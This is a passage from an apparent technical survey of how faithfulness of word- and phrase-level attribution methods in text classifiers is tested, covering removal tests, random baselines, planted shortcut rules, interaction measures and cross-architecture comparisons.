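Leave-one-out perfectly predicts the effect of removing one word, because its scores are measurements of that effect. It is much less accurate than Shapley values on pairs, which it doesn't measure. For example, it predicts that removing "not good" will change the output by −10, when the actual change is −4. The test on pairs therefore counts against leave-one-out, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Shapley values in this tiny example were calculated using every subset in the test.

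With longer texts, an analyst can hold out some subsets of words to test the explanation. The fidelity figures for SPEX came from a test of this kind. The analyst still has to choose which subsets to hold out, and a good fit on one kind of text may not extend to another. An explanation can also fit every partial text and still be wrong about the full review. In the running example, the dividends of the words and pairs reproduce the model's output on all six partial texts exactly but miss its output on the full text by 3, the size of the three-word interaction.

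Phrase scores also need a rule for texts that contain only part of a phrase. If "not good" is scored as one player, its score and the score for "acting" can't be used to predict the model's output for "good acting". A test that removes only whole phrases is fair to these scores, but it can't show whether the phrase was a sensible choice. Testing that also requires scores for the phrase's words or for their interactions.

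Shanklin and colleagues show that the choice of subsets can favour Shapley values just as it favours leave-one-out. They examined a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo for explaining credit refusals to applicants. The procedure combines related facts about an applicant into factors, treats each factor as one player, and reports the factors with the largest Shapley values. They prove that, for reports of a fixed length, this gives the same ranking as a correlation test that weights sets of factors as KernelSHAP does. The proof also applies to one-player scores for phrases, so these scores will win the corresponding test by construction if an analyst samples sets of phrases with those weights.

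### Opposite rankings

The measures can disagree even about a simple model. Shanklin and colleagues construct one with four inputs, where adding an input never lowers the output and the output is 20 when all four are present. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the two top-scored inputs from each.

| Inputs selected | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
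|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one measure. The infidelity test here removes only one input at a time, so it favours the explanation that lists how much the output falls when each of the four inputs is removed alone. Removing input 3 or input 4 alone has a small effect, but removing both lowers the output by 19. Similarly, removing two redundant words can change a classifier's output far more than removing either one.

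Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement wouldn't resolve such disagreements, because the measures test different properties. They recommend choosing a measure according to what the reader will take the explanation to mean. For instance, an editor who may cut a phrase needs comprehensiveness, while someone who will see only a highlighted extract needs sufficiency. Their argument convincingly explains the constructed example, where the outputs are known exactly, but in experiments on real classifiers, noise and unusual inputs also cause disagreement.

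In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) found signs of such problems in BERT and related models. They measured how often scores from five attribution methods did better than random scores for the same text. On average, this happened 39% of the time when measured by comprehensiveness and 35% when measured by sufficiency. Ties counted as failures, which may partly explain the low averages.

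They then tried softer versions, which set some of the numbers representing each word to zero instead of removing the whole word. Words with higher scores got more zeros in the comprehensiveness test and fewer in the sufficiency test. The averages rose to 53% and 46%. The ranking of the attribution methods also changed. DeepLift had the highest success rate with soft comprehensiveness but one of the lowest with the standard version. Beating random scores is a minimum requirement, so these results give more reason to distrust small differences between methods than to trust the soft measures.

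### ICE

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the comparison with random words into the test itself and repeat it with more than one removal method. ICE keeps the top-scored 20% of a text's tokens and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [ p(kept tokens) − p(empty text) ] / [ p(full text) − p(empty text) ]

It then does the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should average about 50%.

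In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting all the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, and an empty text gets 0.50. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The selected words beat 46 of 50 random sets of words, a win rate of 92%. The second removal method, retrieval infill, fills the gaps with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out tokens that strongly suggest a label. With this method, retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

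Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The four English tasks were sentiment on SST-2 and IMDB, inference on e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with human explanations), and news topics. They used 500 texts per task and took word scores from the models' attention weights or gradients. The table shows some of the win rates for the attention scores.

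| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IMDB | 94.9% | 96.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. Changing the removal method moved the win rate across this threshold in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts and lower ones on the long IMDB reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that resembles a review.

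With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method had win rates below 50%, so their explanations did worse than random words. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often picked out function words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. But half of the 18 were within five points of 50%, and the published margins of error for other combinations are between about 2 and 5.5 points, so fewer than 18 are clear failures.

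The win rates had no detectable correlation with how well the selected words matched human explanations on e-SNLI. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to test faithfulness and plausibility separately.

Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of their method with the ERASER measures shows why the random baseline matters. They applied both to the written reasoning of ten large models, removing sentences instead of tokens. The verdicts on comprehensiveness disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those disagreements only the ERASER verdict was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was 20%. Removing almost any sentences damaged the output, so a large fall was weak evidence that the selected sentences mattered more than others. The rate of disagreement depends on the cut-offs, which were 0.5 for comprehensiveness and 55% for the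 win rate.

ICE's main results are of limited relevance to fine-tuned classifiers, because the models received instructions in a prompt. Prompt wording had a large effect. GPT-2's win rate for gradients on e-SNLI ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts, while its accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, about chance for three labels.

In a smaller experiment with BERT, LIME's selection was significantly better than random for 11.4% of the 500 SST-2 texts, and the rate for three other methods was 0%. Those three methods may still have beaten the random sets on some texts, because this test cannot produce a rate between 0% and 10%. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and the correction for testing 500 texts at once requires at least 50 of them to reach that minimum before any counts as significant.

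Basu and Chakraborty score tokens, not phrases. A version for phrases would need to draw random runs of words of the same length as the selected phrase, for the reason given above. The results of removing the phrase would also need to be reported separately from the results of keeping it, since ICE's main results only cover keeping the selected words.

### Gaming the measures

An explanation can also score well because someone has changed the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector for texts with words missing. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and accuracy on them don't change. For texts with words missing, the system returns whatever output improves the explanation's score.

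On Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66. The explanations were no better than before, and the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. The same trick raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65.

Comparing LIME's words with random words also reveals the trick. LIME's lead over random words was 0.11 with the original classifier and only 0.01 with the altered system. An auditor who looked only at LIME's score of 0.66 would think the explanations were excellent. Comparing it with random selections of the same size would show that removing almost any words had the same effect.

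## Testing scores on models whose rule is known

Researchers can avoid some of the circularity of removal tests by deciding in advance what the classifier should rely on. They plant a rule, confirm that the model follows it, and check whether an explanation identifies the words in the rule. For example, a researcher could add "velvet" to hundreds of film reviews and label them all "negative". If the fine-tuned classifier then labels almost any review containing "velvet" negative, that word should get the strongest score. Zheng and colleagues applied the same idea in their toy functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes planted shortcuts as valuable because they provide a controlled standard for what the model relies on, whereas human annotations only show what people consider evidence.

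### Shortcuts planted in training data

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of rule:

- Single token: "#0" or "#1" determines the label.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: "#0" before "#1" means one label, and the reverse order means the other.

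The added examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the rules with two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the training data included that token both with and without the other.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts where the rule determined every label, their BERT and LSTM classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label.

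The table shows the precision of three scoring methods on SST-2. Precision is the share of the top-scored one or two tokens that belonged to the rule.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
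| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient size was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. A test with single tokens would have missed this weakness. LIME's precision for BERT on the token-in-context rule fell from 0.88 to 0.62 when it replaced tokens with mask tokens instead of unknown-word tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's fine-tuning includes unknown-word tokens but not mask tokens. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

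Precision also leaves out much of what the classifier learned. A method can get perfect precision on the ordered pair by ranking both tokens at the top, without showing that they work only together or that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues left methods designed for interactions, such as Integrated Directional Gradients, for later work.

### TextFocus

Another approach uses ordinary sentences instead of planted tokens. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) joined fragments of documents from different classes. An explanation passed if the word it scored highest for the predicted class came from a fragment with that label.

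Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, extended this test to every word score. They joined two or four correctly classified sentences into a "mosaic", half of them from the class to be explained. Scores in favour of the class should then fall in its own sentences, and scores against it should fall in the others. To calculate TextFocus, they divided each sentence's scores by its length, then took the share of the summed absolute scores that met this condition. Random scores get about 0.5.

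On three DistilBERT classifiers, integrated gradients had an average TextFocus between 0.83 and 0.94, and LIME between 0.85 and 0.90. Four other methods were close to 0.5. One of them, which averages each word's gradient values, also did badly in Bastings and colleagues' test, with a precision of about 0.4 for BERT. When Mariotti and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network with random parameters, the average TextFocus fell from 0.91 to 0.51, as it should if the measure depends on what the classifier has learned.

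TextFocus can't show whether a method found the right words within a sentence. Suppose a mosaic contains "not good acting" and "gripping, beautiful", the two sentences don't interact, and the class to be explained is "negative". A method that wrongly gave "acting" all the credit for the first sentence could get a perfect 1. The Owen values calculated earlier are correct but would get 0.98, because "good" has a small positive score inside a negative sentence. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a sentence may contain real evidence for the other class.

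### Code words in Delaunay's test

Delaunay added rules to the instructions given to the Qwen3.5-based decision models. Each rule required the model to classify a medical note as "immediate" if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", regardless of the patient's symptoms. The notes described routine cases, which had less than a 2% chance of an "immediate" label without the rule. The explanation methods removed words from the note but left the instructions unchanged.

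The suite has 86 cases. Sixteen have a single code word, 16 have an OR rule with two code words, 12 have an OR rule with three, and 16 have an AND rule that requires two words together. The remaining 26 test capitalised code words and decoys. Delaunay asked about each case twice, once as a choice between three levels of urgency and once as a yes/no question, which gives 172 evaluations per model.

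The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, followed the rule in only 33.7% of evaluations. The other four followed it in 88.4% to 96.5%. Delaunay analysed the explanations only where the model followed the rule, because an explanation that leaves out "velvet" may be correct if the model did not use the word either. This part of the study covers the four models with up to 9 billion parameters.

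The table gives the precision of the word scores. For example, if a rule has two code words, precision is the share of the two top-scored words that are code words.

| Rule | Evaluations | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Two-word OR | 28 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Three-word OR | 28 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
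| Two-word AND | 26 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Single word with decoy | 24 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Leave-one-out understates the effect of code words under OR rules, because any one code word is enough to satisfy the rule. With two code words, deleting one left the probability of "immediate" between 0.97 and 0.999, so a code word could score lower than an ordinary word with a small, accidental effect.

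KernelSHAP also uses texts in which the other code words are missing, so each code word in a perfect three-word OR rule scores 1/3.

LIME probably did worse because it gives most weight to nearly complete texts. Both of the other code words will be missing only about 1% of the time if a random tenth of the words are missing, compared with about 25% if half are.

Scores can be inaccurate even when precision is perfect. For the three-word OR rule, KernelSHAP gave 81% of the total positive credit to the code words and the other 19% to words outside the rule. Some of that 19% may reflect the model's real behaviour, since a model can follow the rule and still respond slightly to other words, and some may be sampling error.

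### Why word scores cannot tell AND from OR

KernelSHAP found the code words under both kinds of rule, but its scores don't show which rule the model followed. To see why, suppose the output is 1 when the model predicts "immediate" and 0 otherwise, and no other word has any effect.

| Code words present | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| velvet | 0 | 1 |
| cobalt | 0 | 1 |
| velvet and cobalt | 1 | 1 |

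Under AND, "velvet" contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second. Under OR, these values are swapped. Its average contribution is 0.5 under both rules, and the same is true of "cobalt".

A more accurate estimate of the Shapley value cannot change this, because the efficiency axiom requires the two scores to add up to 1 and the symmetry axiom requires them to be equal. Both scores must therefore be 0.5.

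Scoring the pair as a group doesn't help either. The phrase-alone, removal, one-player and summed scores are all 1 under both rules. The interaction does distinguish them:

AND: v(both) − v(velvet) − v(cobalt) + v(none) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1

OR: v(both) − v(velvet) − v(cobalt) + v(none) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

Leave-one-out scores also differ, since each code word gets 1 under AND and 0 under OR. But irrelevant words also get 0, so the difference is useful only to someone who already knows the code words.

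### Recovering the rule from interactions

Delaunay next measured the interactions between pairs of top-scored words, using up to 64 model calls per note. A rule counted as recovered if the strongest interactions were between the code words and had the right sign, positive for AND and negative for OR. The table compares three ways to measure the interactions: the Shapley interaction index, Archipelago's average over two contexts, and a single measurement with all other words present.

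| Rule | Measure | Recovered on probabilities | Recovered on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word OR | Shapley interaction index | 82.1% | 100% |
| | Archipelago-style | 82.1% | 100% |
| | Other words present | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Three-word OR | Shapley interaction index | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| | Archipelago-style | 53.6% | 89.3% |
| | Other words present | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Two-word AND | Shapley interaction index | 100% | 92.0% |
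| | Archipelago-style | 100% | 92.0% |
| | Other words present | 96.0% | 92.0% |

The 3.6% follows from the rule. With the third code word absent, the interaction between the other two is −1, as in the calculation above. With the third word present, the output is always 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. An interaction measured only in the full note is therefore zero on either scale. The Shapley interaction index averages the two cases, so each pair scores −0.5.

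Delaunay attributes the advantage of log-odds on OR rules to saturation. This can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect three-word OR rule gives each pair −0.5 on probabilities too. For that rule, the interactions measured on probabilities had the right sign 96.4% of the time, but only 84.5% of the top-ranked pairs were pairs of code words. Most failures therefore seem to be cases where a pair containing an ordinary word outranked a pair of code words. The test doesn't show why this happened less often on log-odds.

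For AND rules, probabilities did slightly better than log-odds (100% versus 92%), but the gap comes from only about two evaluations, so it is weak evidence for preferring probabilities. When either code word is missing, the probability of "immediate" is close to zero. Log-odds magnify tiny changes in that range, which could make an ordinary word appear to interact with a code word.

### Limits of the code-word test

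The samples are smaller than the size of the suite suggests. The obedience rates imply about 530 usable evaluations for the four models, but the precision results cover only 148, and Delaunay doesn't explain the difference. One note can also produce eight evaluations, from four models and two forms of the question, so the 28 evaluations of an OR rule could come from as few as four notes. The precision of random rankings also suggests that there were few notes. It was 0 on the two-word OR rule and 0.405 on the three-word rule, and many independent random rankings would be unlikely to differ so much.

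Another limitation is that the rule is in the prompt. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pando*, a benchmark of models with hidden rules, that an explanation method could succeed by reading a rule in the prompt instead of recovering what the model has learned. Delaunay's methods couldn't do this, since they only altered the note and recorded the output. But the model could compare the note with the code words in its instructions. A fine-tuned classifier must store the link between a word and a label in its parameters, and it may respond less sharply.

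The search for interactions also covered only pairs of top-scored words, so it can't find a word that the first step misses. Suppose a rule requires "velvet" or "cobalt" but not both. The output is 1 for either word alone and 0 for the two together. Both Shapley values are then 0, although the interaction is −2, so neither word would probably enter the search. Negation can create the same problem. In "not good acting", "good" has a Shapley value of 0 but a Shapley interaction index of −4.5 with "not". In Delaunay's AND and OR rules, no word reverses the effect of another.

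Finally, every code word is a unit by itself. The AND rule requires two words anywhere in the note rather than a phrase, so the results can't show whether a method finds where a phrase begins and ends.

### What a test with planted phrases would need

To test phrase scores, researchers could plant an invented phrase, such as "velvet harbour", in the training data of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. Some training texts should contain only "velvet" or only "harbour", with their labels unchanged, as in Bastings and colleagues' two-token rules. Otherwise, the classifier could learn to respond to only one of the words. If the rule is meant to apply only to the exact phrase, the training data would also need texts with the words far apart or in reverse order.

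The rule should also give different correct answers for different phrase scores. If "velvet harbour" always added 4 to the log-odds of "negative" and interacted with nothing else, all four phrase scores would be 4, and the test couldn't tell them apart. A better rule would have the phrase add 4 unless "zenith" is also in the text. In a text containing all three words, where nothing else matters, the correct scores are:

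| Score for "velvet harbour" | Correct value |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 4 |
| Removal | 0 |
| One player | 2 |
| Summed | 1.33 |

Researchers can set the log-odds indirectly by choosing how often a label appears in the training texts. If 98% of the training texts that meet the condition are labelled "negative", the classifier should learn log-odds of about 4 for them. Researchers would then need to run it on all eight combinations of the three words, in many different reviews, to check that it also follows the rule when the phrase is incomplete. A second classifier, trained the same way but without the planted texts, would show whether the words have any effect without them.

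To test methods that find phrases, the researchers could compare the planted phrase "velvet harbour" with "velvet" alone, with longer runs of words such as "the velvet harbour", and with other runs of the same length. A method that always returns the longest run would include the planted phrase but wouldn't identify where it starts and ends.

The test would need many rules and models. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Google model, each on a random rule using one to four of ten labelled facts. They kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on their rule. A language model then received ten examples with scores from an explanation method and tried to work out the rule. With the best method, which was based on gradients, its F1 score for naming the right facts fell from 98.6% for rules with one fact to 56.7% for rules with four. Some of this decline happens because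 a complicated rule is hard to infer from ten examples, but it is still a reason to plant phrases of several lengths.

The removal method needs testing too. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to 100% accuracy on artificial languages. In one language, a string is valid only if its first two symbols match, so a faithful method should find the strongest interaction between those two. They scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it always ranked the right interaction highest and about 0.5 is chance. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 when zero vectors replaced the missing symbols and 1.00 when the replacements came from valid strings. In a language of nested brackets, it scored 0.555 with zero vectors and 0.989 with replacements that suited the remaining symbols.

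These results didn't carry over to natural language. For RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the index scored slightly better with zero vectors (0.746) than with replacement words drawn at random according to their frequency (0.714). The standard in that experiment was a parser's links between words, which RoBERTa may not use, so the standard rather than the method could explain the lower scores. Planting phrases in real reviews would avoid that uncertainty and keep the language close to the text the classifier normally processes.

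## Comparing phrase scores across architectures

Suppose that a developer replaces a BERT classifier with one built on a Llama model, and the one-player score for "not good" changes from −3 to −1.5. The new classifier may rely less on the phrase, the explanation method may describe it less accurately, or all of its log-odds may be smaller. A comparison between architectures therefore has to separate three questions:

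- Do the two models use the same phrases?
- Does one explanation method describe both models equally well?
- Do the scores share a scale?

If the Llama classifier's log-odds were exactly half of BERT's for every set of words in "not good acting", its phrase scores would also be half as large. "Not good" would still account for three-quarters of the change in output in both models (−3 out of −4 in BERT, −1.5 out of −2 in Llama). The models would use the same phrases, and exact Shapley calculations would describe both equally well, but the scores would be on different scales.

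### What to hold fixed

Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split text in different places. One may keep "unloading" whole while another splits it into "un" and "loading". *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* handles a similar mismatch between languages by adding scores after calculating them, so that the German "20" and "Uhr" together correspond to "8pm". For removal-based scores, it is better to choose the words or phrases first and remove each one whole in both models, because the sum of the parts' scores can differ from the score of the whole, as an earlier section showed.

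A rule such as "keep the top 20% of tokens" also selects different amounts of text under different tokenisers. But splitting words into many tokens doesn't always make explanations worse. GPT-2's tokeniser expands Hindi text about 8.1-fold and French 1.8-fold, yet Basu and Chakraborty found that tokens chosen by GPT-2's attention scores beat random tokens about 65% of the time in Hindi and only 16% in French.

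The removal method is harder to keep the same across architectures, because BERT has a mask token and most decoders don't. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) used mask tokens for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa but had to use an end-of-sequence token for GPT-2. Deletion can be applied to every model but suits decoders better than encoders. Since no choice is neutral, an analyst should repeat the comparison with a second removal method and distrust any difference that appears with only one.

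The comparison also depends on which output is scored. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) explains the logit of the predicted class in BERT and RoBERTa. In LLaMA and Qwen, which write the label after the prompt, it explains the logit of a label token such as "1". A word that raises the logits of "1" and "0" by 2 each would score 2, even though it favours neither label. Subtracting one label's logit from the other's removes this problem and gives log-odds in both kinds of model.

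A difference in scores may only mean that one model misclassified the text, so accuracy and the choice of texts matter. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) keeps only models whose accuracy doesn't differ significantly, and only texts on which they all predict the same label. This is sensible, but it leaves out the texts on which the models are most likely to use different phrases. Comparisons should report the share of texts left out next to the result.

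### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. If dᵢ is the difference between phrase i's ranks in the two models, and no phrases tie, the formula for n phrases is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Top-k overlap, a simpler measure, is the share of one model's k highest-scored phrases that are also among the other's k highest. The table gives invented scores in favour of "negative" for five phrases in a review.

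| Phrase | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| dragged on | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| the plot | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| at times | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| this film | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Models A and B differ only in the order of phrases that hardly matter. Models A and C differ in whether "not good" or "the plot" ranks as the strongest evidence. The rank correlation is 0.6 for both pairs, because two phrases move by two places in each. The top-2 overlap is 100% for A and B but 50% for A and C.

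Overlap also has a weakness, because it depends on k and the number of phrases. Two random selections of two phrases out of five overlap by 40% on average, so 50% is close to chance. Neither measure shows that B's main scores are half the size of A's. To check the scale, an analyst has to compare the scores themselves, for example as shares of the total change in log-odds.

### Normalised AOPC

AOPC, the average fall in output as the top-scored words disappear, seems to offer a direct answer to whether a method explains two models equally well. Edin and colleagues show why it doesn't, using two models that simply add up the contributions of four inputs. The contributions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. (Their AOPC leaves out the starting point, where nothing is missing.)

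With a perfect ranking, the total fall in the first model is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. In the second model it is 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are correct, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer inputs. Even a faulty explanation of the second model, which ranks the input worth 0.2 above the one worth 0.7, scores 0.775, higher than the perfect explanation of the first.

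Interactions also change the range of possible AOPC values. The range is 0.325 to 0.6 for a model built from OR rules, and 0.65 to 0.925 for the same model with AND rules. The worst possible ranking for the AND model therefore scores higher than the best possible ranking for the OR model.

The remedy is to rescale AOPC between its limits for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

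Both perfect explanations above now get 1, and the faulty one gets (0.775 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.77. Trying every order is feasible only for short texts, so Edin and colleagues use a search like Zhou and Shah's, which keeps only the best partial orders. If it keeps five, a text of 100 words takes about 50,000 evaluations, or roughly a minute with BERT. For models that classify news topics, it had to keep 1,000 before the limits settled. To compare phrase scores, the search would remove whole phrases, and the text would have to be divided into the same phrases for both models.

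Edin and colleagues applied this normalisation to twelve classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short restaurant reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was typically about 0.8 for one BERT model and 0.3 for one RoBERTa model, so a score of 0.25 would be poor for the BERT model but close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model. Normalising hardly changed which explanation method did best on a given model, but it often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations. Eleven published studies had compared models without normalising.

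Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer reviews, the best method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. This is better evidence that the method suits the BERT model more, although the scores still depend on how each model handles mask tokens.

When the highest possible score on a model is unknown, another method's score on that model can sometimes be used instead. In the 2020 tests of HEDGE, LIME's AOPC was 0.134 on BERT and 0.473 on a convolutional network. A low maximum on BERT cannot explain the difference, because leave-one-out scored much higher than LIME on BERT.

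### Two baselines

Attributing a difference in phrase scores to architecture requires two baselines, one from repeated training of the same architecture and one from repeated explanations of the same model. Suppose the top five phrases of a BERT and a Llama classifier overlap by 60%. If two BERT classifiers fine-tuned with different random seeds also overlap by 60%, changing the architecture has made no visible difference. If two KernelSHAP runs on a single BERT classifier overlap by only 60%, the method is too noisy to show whether the models differ.

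*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) separates the noise between repeated explanations of one model from the variation between training runs. (The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally accurate models that reach their predictions differently.) On tabular data, repeated explanations of one model became more alike as the number of samples rose. More computation can therefore reduce this noise, but not the variation between training runs.

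*More Than Words* (2021) measured both kinds of variation for text. When SHAP was run ten times on the same model, the top sentences overlapped more than the top tokens. On IMDB reviews, the median gain was 20 points for BERT, 14 for DistilBERT and 5 for RoBERTa. Because the gain differs so much between architectures, each model needs its own estimate of the noise. For two BERT classifiers that differed only in their initialisation, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of reviews. Some of these matches are due to chance, since the top quarter of a four-sentence review is one sentence, and two random choices would match a quarter of the time.

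The most detailed evidence on how scores vary between training runs comes from Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, 100 times to tell news from opinion, changing only the random seed. They then scored the tokens in ten press excerpts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the tokens. This method always gives the same scores for the same model and text, so all the variation came from training.

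All 100 models gave the same label for eight of the ten excerpts, but their explanations differed. In the four excerpts that Bogaert and colleagues plot, the correlation between one model's scores and the average of the others levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. The correlation was much lower for the top-scored word alone.

These figures overstate how similar two individual models are, because averaging removes much of the noise. If the runs vary independently and equally around a common pattern, the correlation between two runs is roughly the square of these values, or 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion. A correlation of 0.2 between BERT and Llama on opinion articles would then be no lower than one might expect between two runs of the same model.

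In *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, Bogaert (2025) found that the variation also depends on the structure of the text, the difficulty of the task, the precision of the model's weights and whether some parameters are frozen during fine-tuning. Developers often freeze most parameters of a large decoder but fine-tune all of a BERT model, so a baseline measured on BERT may not hold for the decoder.

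Varying only the fine-tuning seed probably understates how much scores vary within an architecture. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that initial weights affected explanations more than data order or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). In a fine-tuned classifier, the only initial weights that change with the seed are those of the small classification layer, because the rest are pre-trained. BERT and Llama come from separate pre-training runs on different data, so a difference between their scores may have nothing to do with architecture.

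A simple test compares the similarity within and between the two groups of models, then repeats the comparison for every other way of dividing the same models into two equal groups. The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs per architecture, there are only ten divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four runs per architecture, there are 35 divisions and the minimum is 0.029, so the test needs at least four to reach the usual 5% level.

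### Interactions shared by two models

In 2024, Chen, Lou and colleagues looked for combinations of words shared by different models. They compared BERT-base with BERT-large, both fine-tuned on SST-2. They also compared LLaMA with OPT-1.3B, which were not fine-tuned and predicted the next word of a passage. In each text they chose up to ten words as players and left the other words in place.

They first ran their search for a short list of AND and OR terms twice on the same model and sentence, from different random starting points. The top 100 terms from the two runs overlapped by 10.9% to 20.9%, depending on the model and the type of term. The 21% mentioned earlier is the highest of these four results. Ten words give 1,024 possible AND terms, so two random lists of 100 would overlap by about 10%. The overlap for BERT-base's AND terms, 10.9%, was barely higher than that.

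Extra evaluations can't fix this, because the search already used every masked version of the text, and many different lists of terms fit those outputs exactly.

Their remedy was to search for the terms of both models together. Instead of adding up the sizes of all the terms, the new rule charges mainly for the larger of the two models' values for each set of words. Suppose each model needs one term of size 3. If both terms belong to "not good", the charge is 3, but if one belongs to "not good" and the other to "not acting", it is 6. The old rule charges 6 either way. (A smaller penalty on all terms, which stops the search from adding superfluous ones, is the same in both cases.)

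For one sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their top 50 terms under the new rule and 16 under the old one. The new rule rewards agreement, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the models agree. Applying the rule to two classifiers trained on unrelated tasks could show how much sharing it creates by itself.

The 16 shared terms found without that reward are more interesting, because two random lists would share only about one. But this 32% overlap (16 of 50) is higher than the overlap between two searches on the same model. Two different models can't really be more alike than a model is to itself, so the higher figure must come from differences in the sentences, starting points or list lengths. A fair baseline would keep all three the same.

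Chen, Lou and colleagues consider interactions more faithful when different models share them. Shared interactions could help to show which patterns belong to the task, but faithfulness is about what one particular model does. If only one of two classifiers has learned a shortcut based on "velvet", its interactions with "velvet" are real even though the other classifier doesn't have them.

They also report that LLaMA and Aquila-7B, another language model, share more interactions than the two BERT models do, and suggest that large models converge on the same interactions. The difference in task could also explain this result, because the BERT models classified reviews while the others predicted words.

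### Why longer interactions agree less

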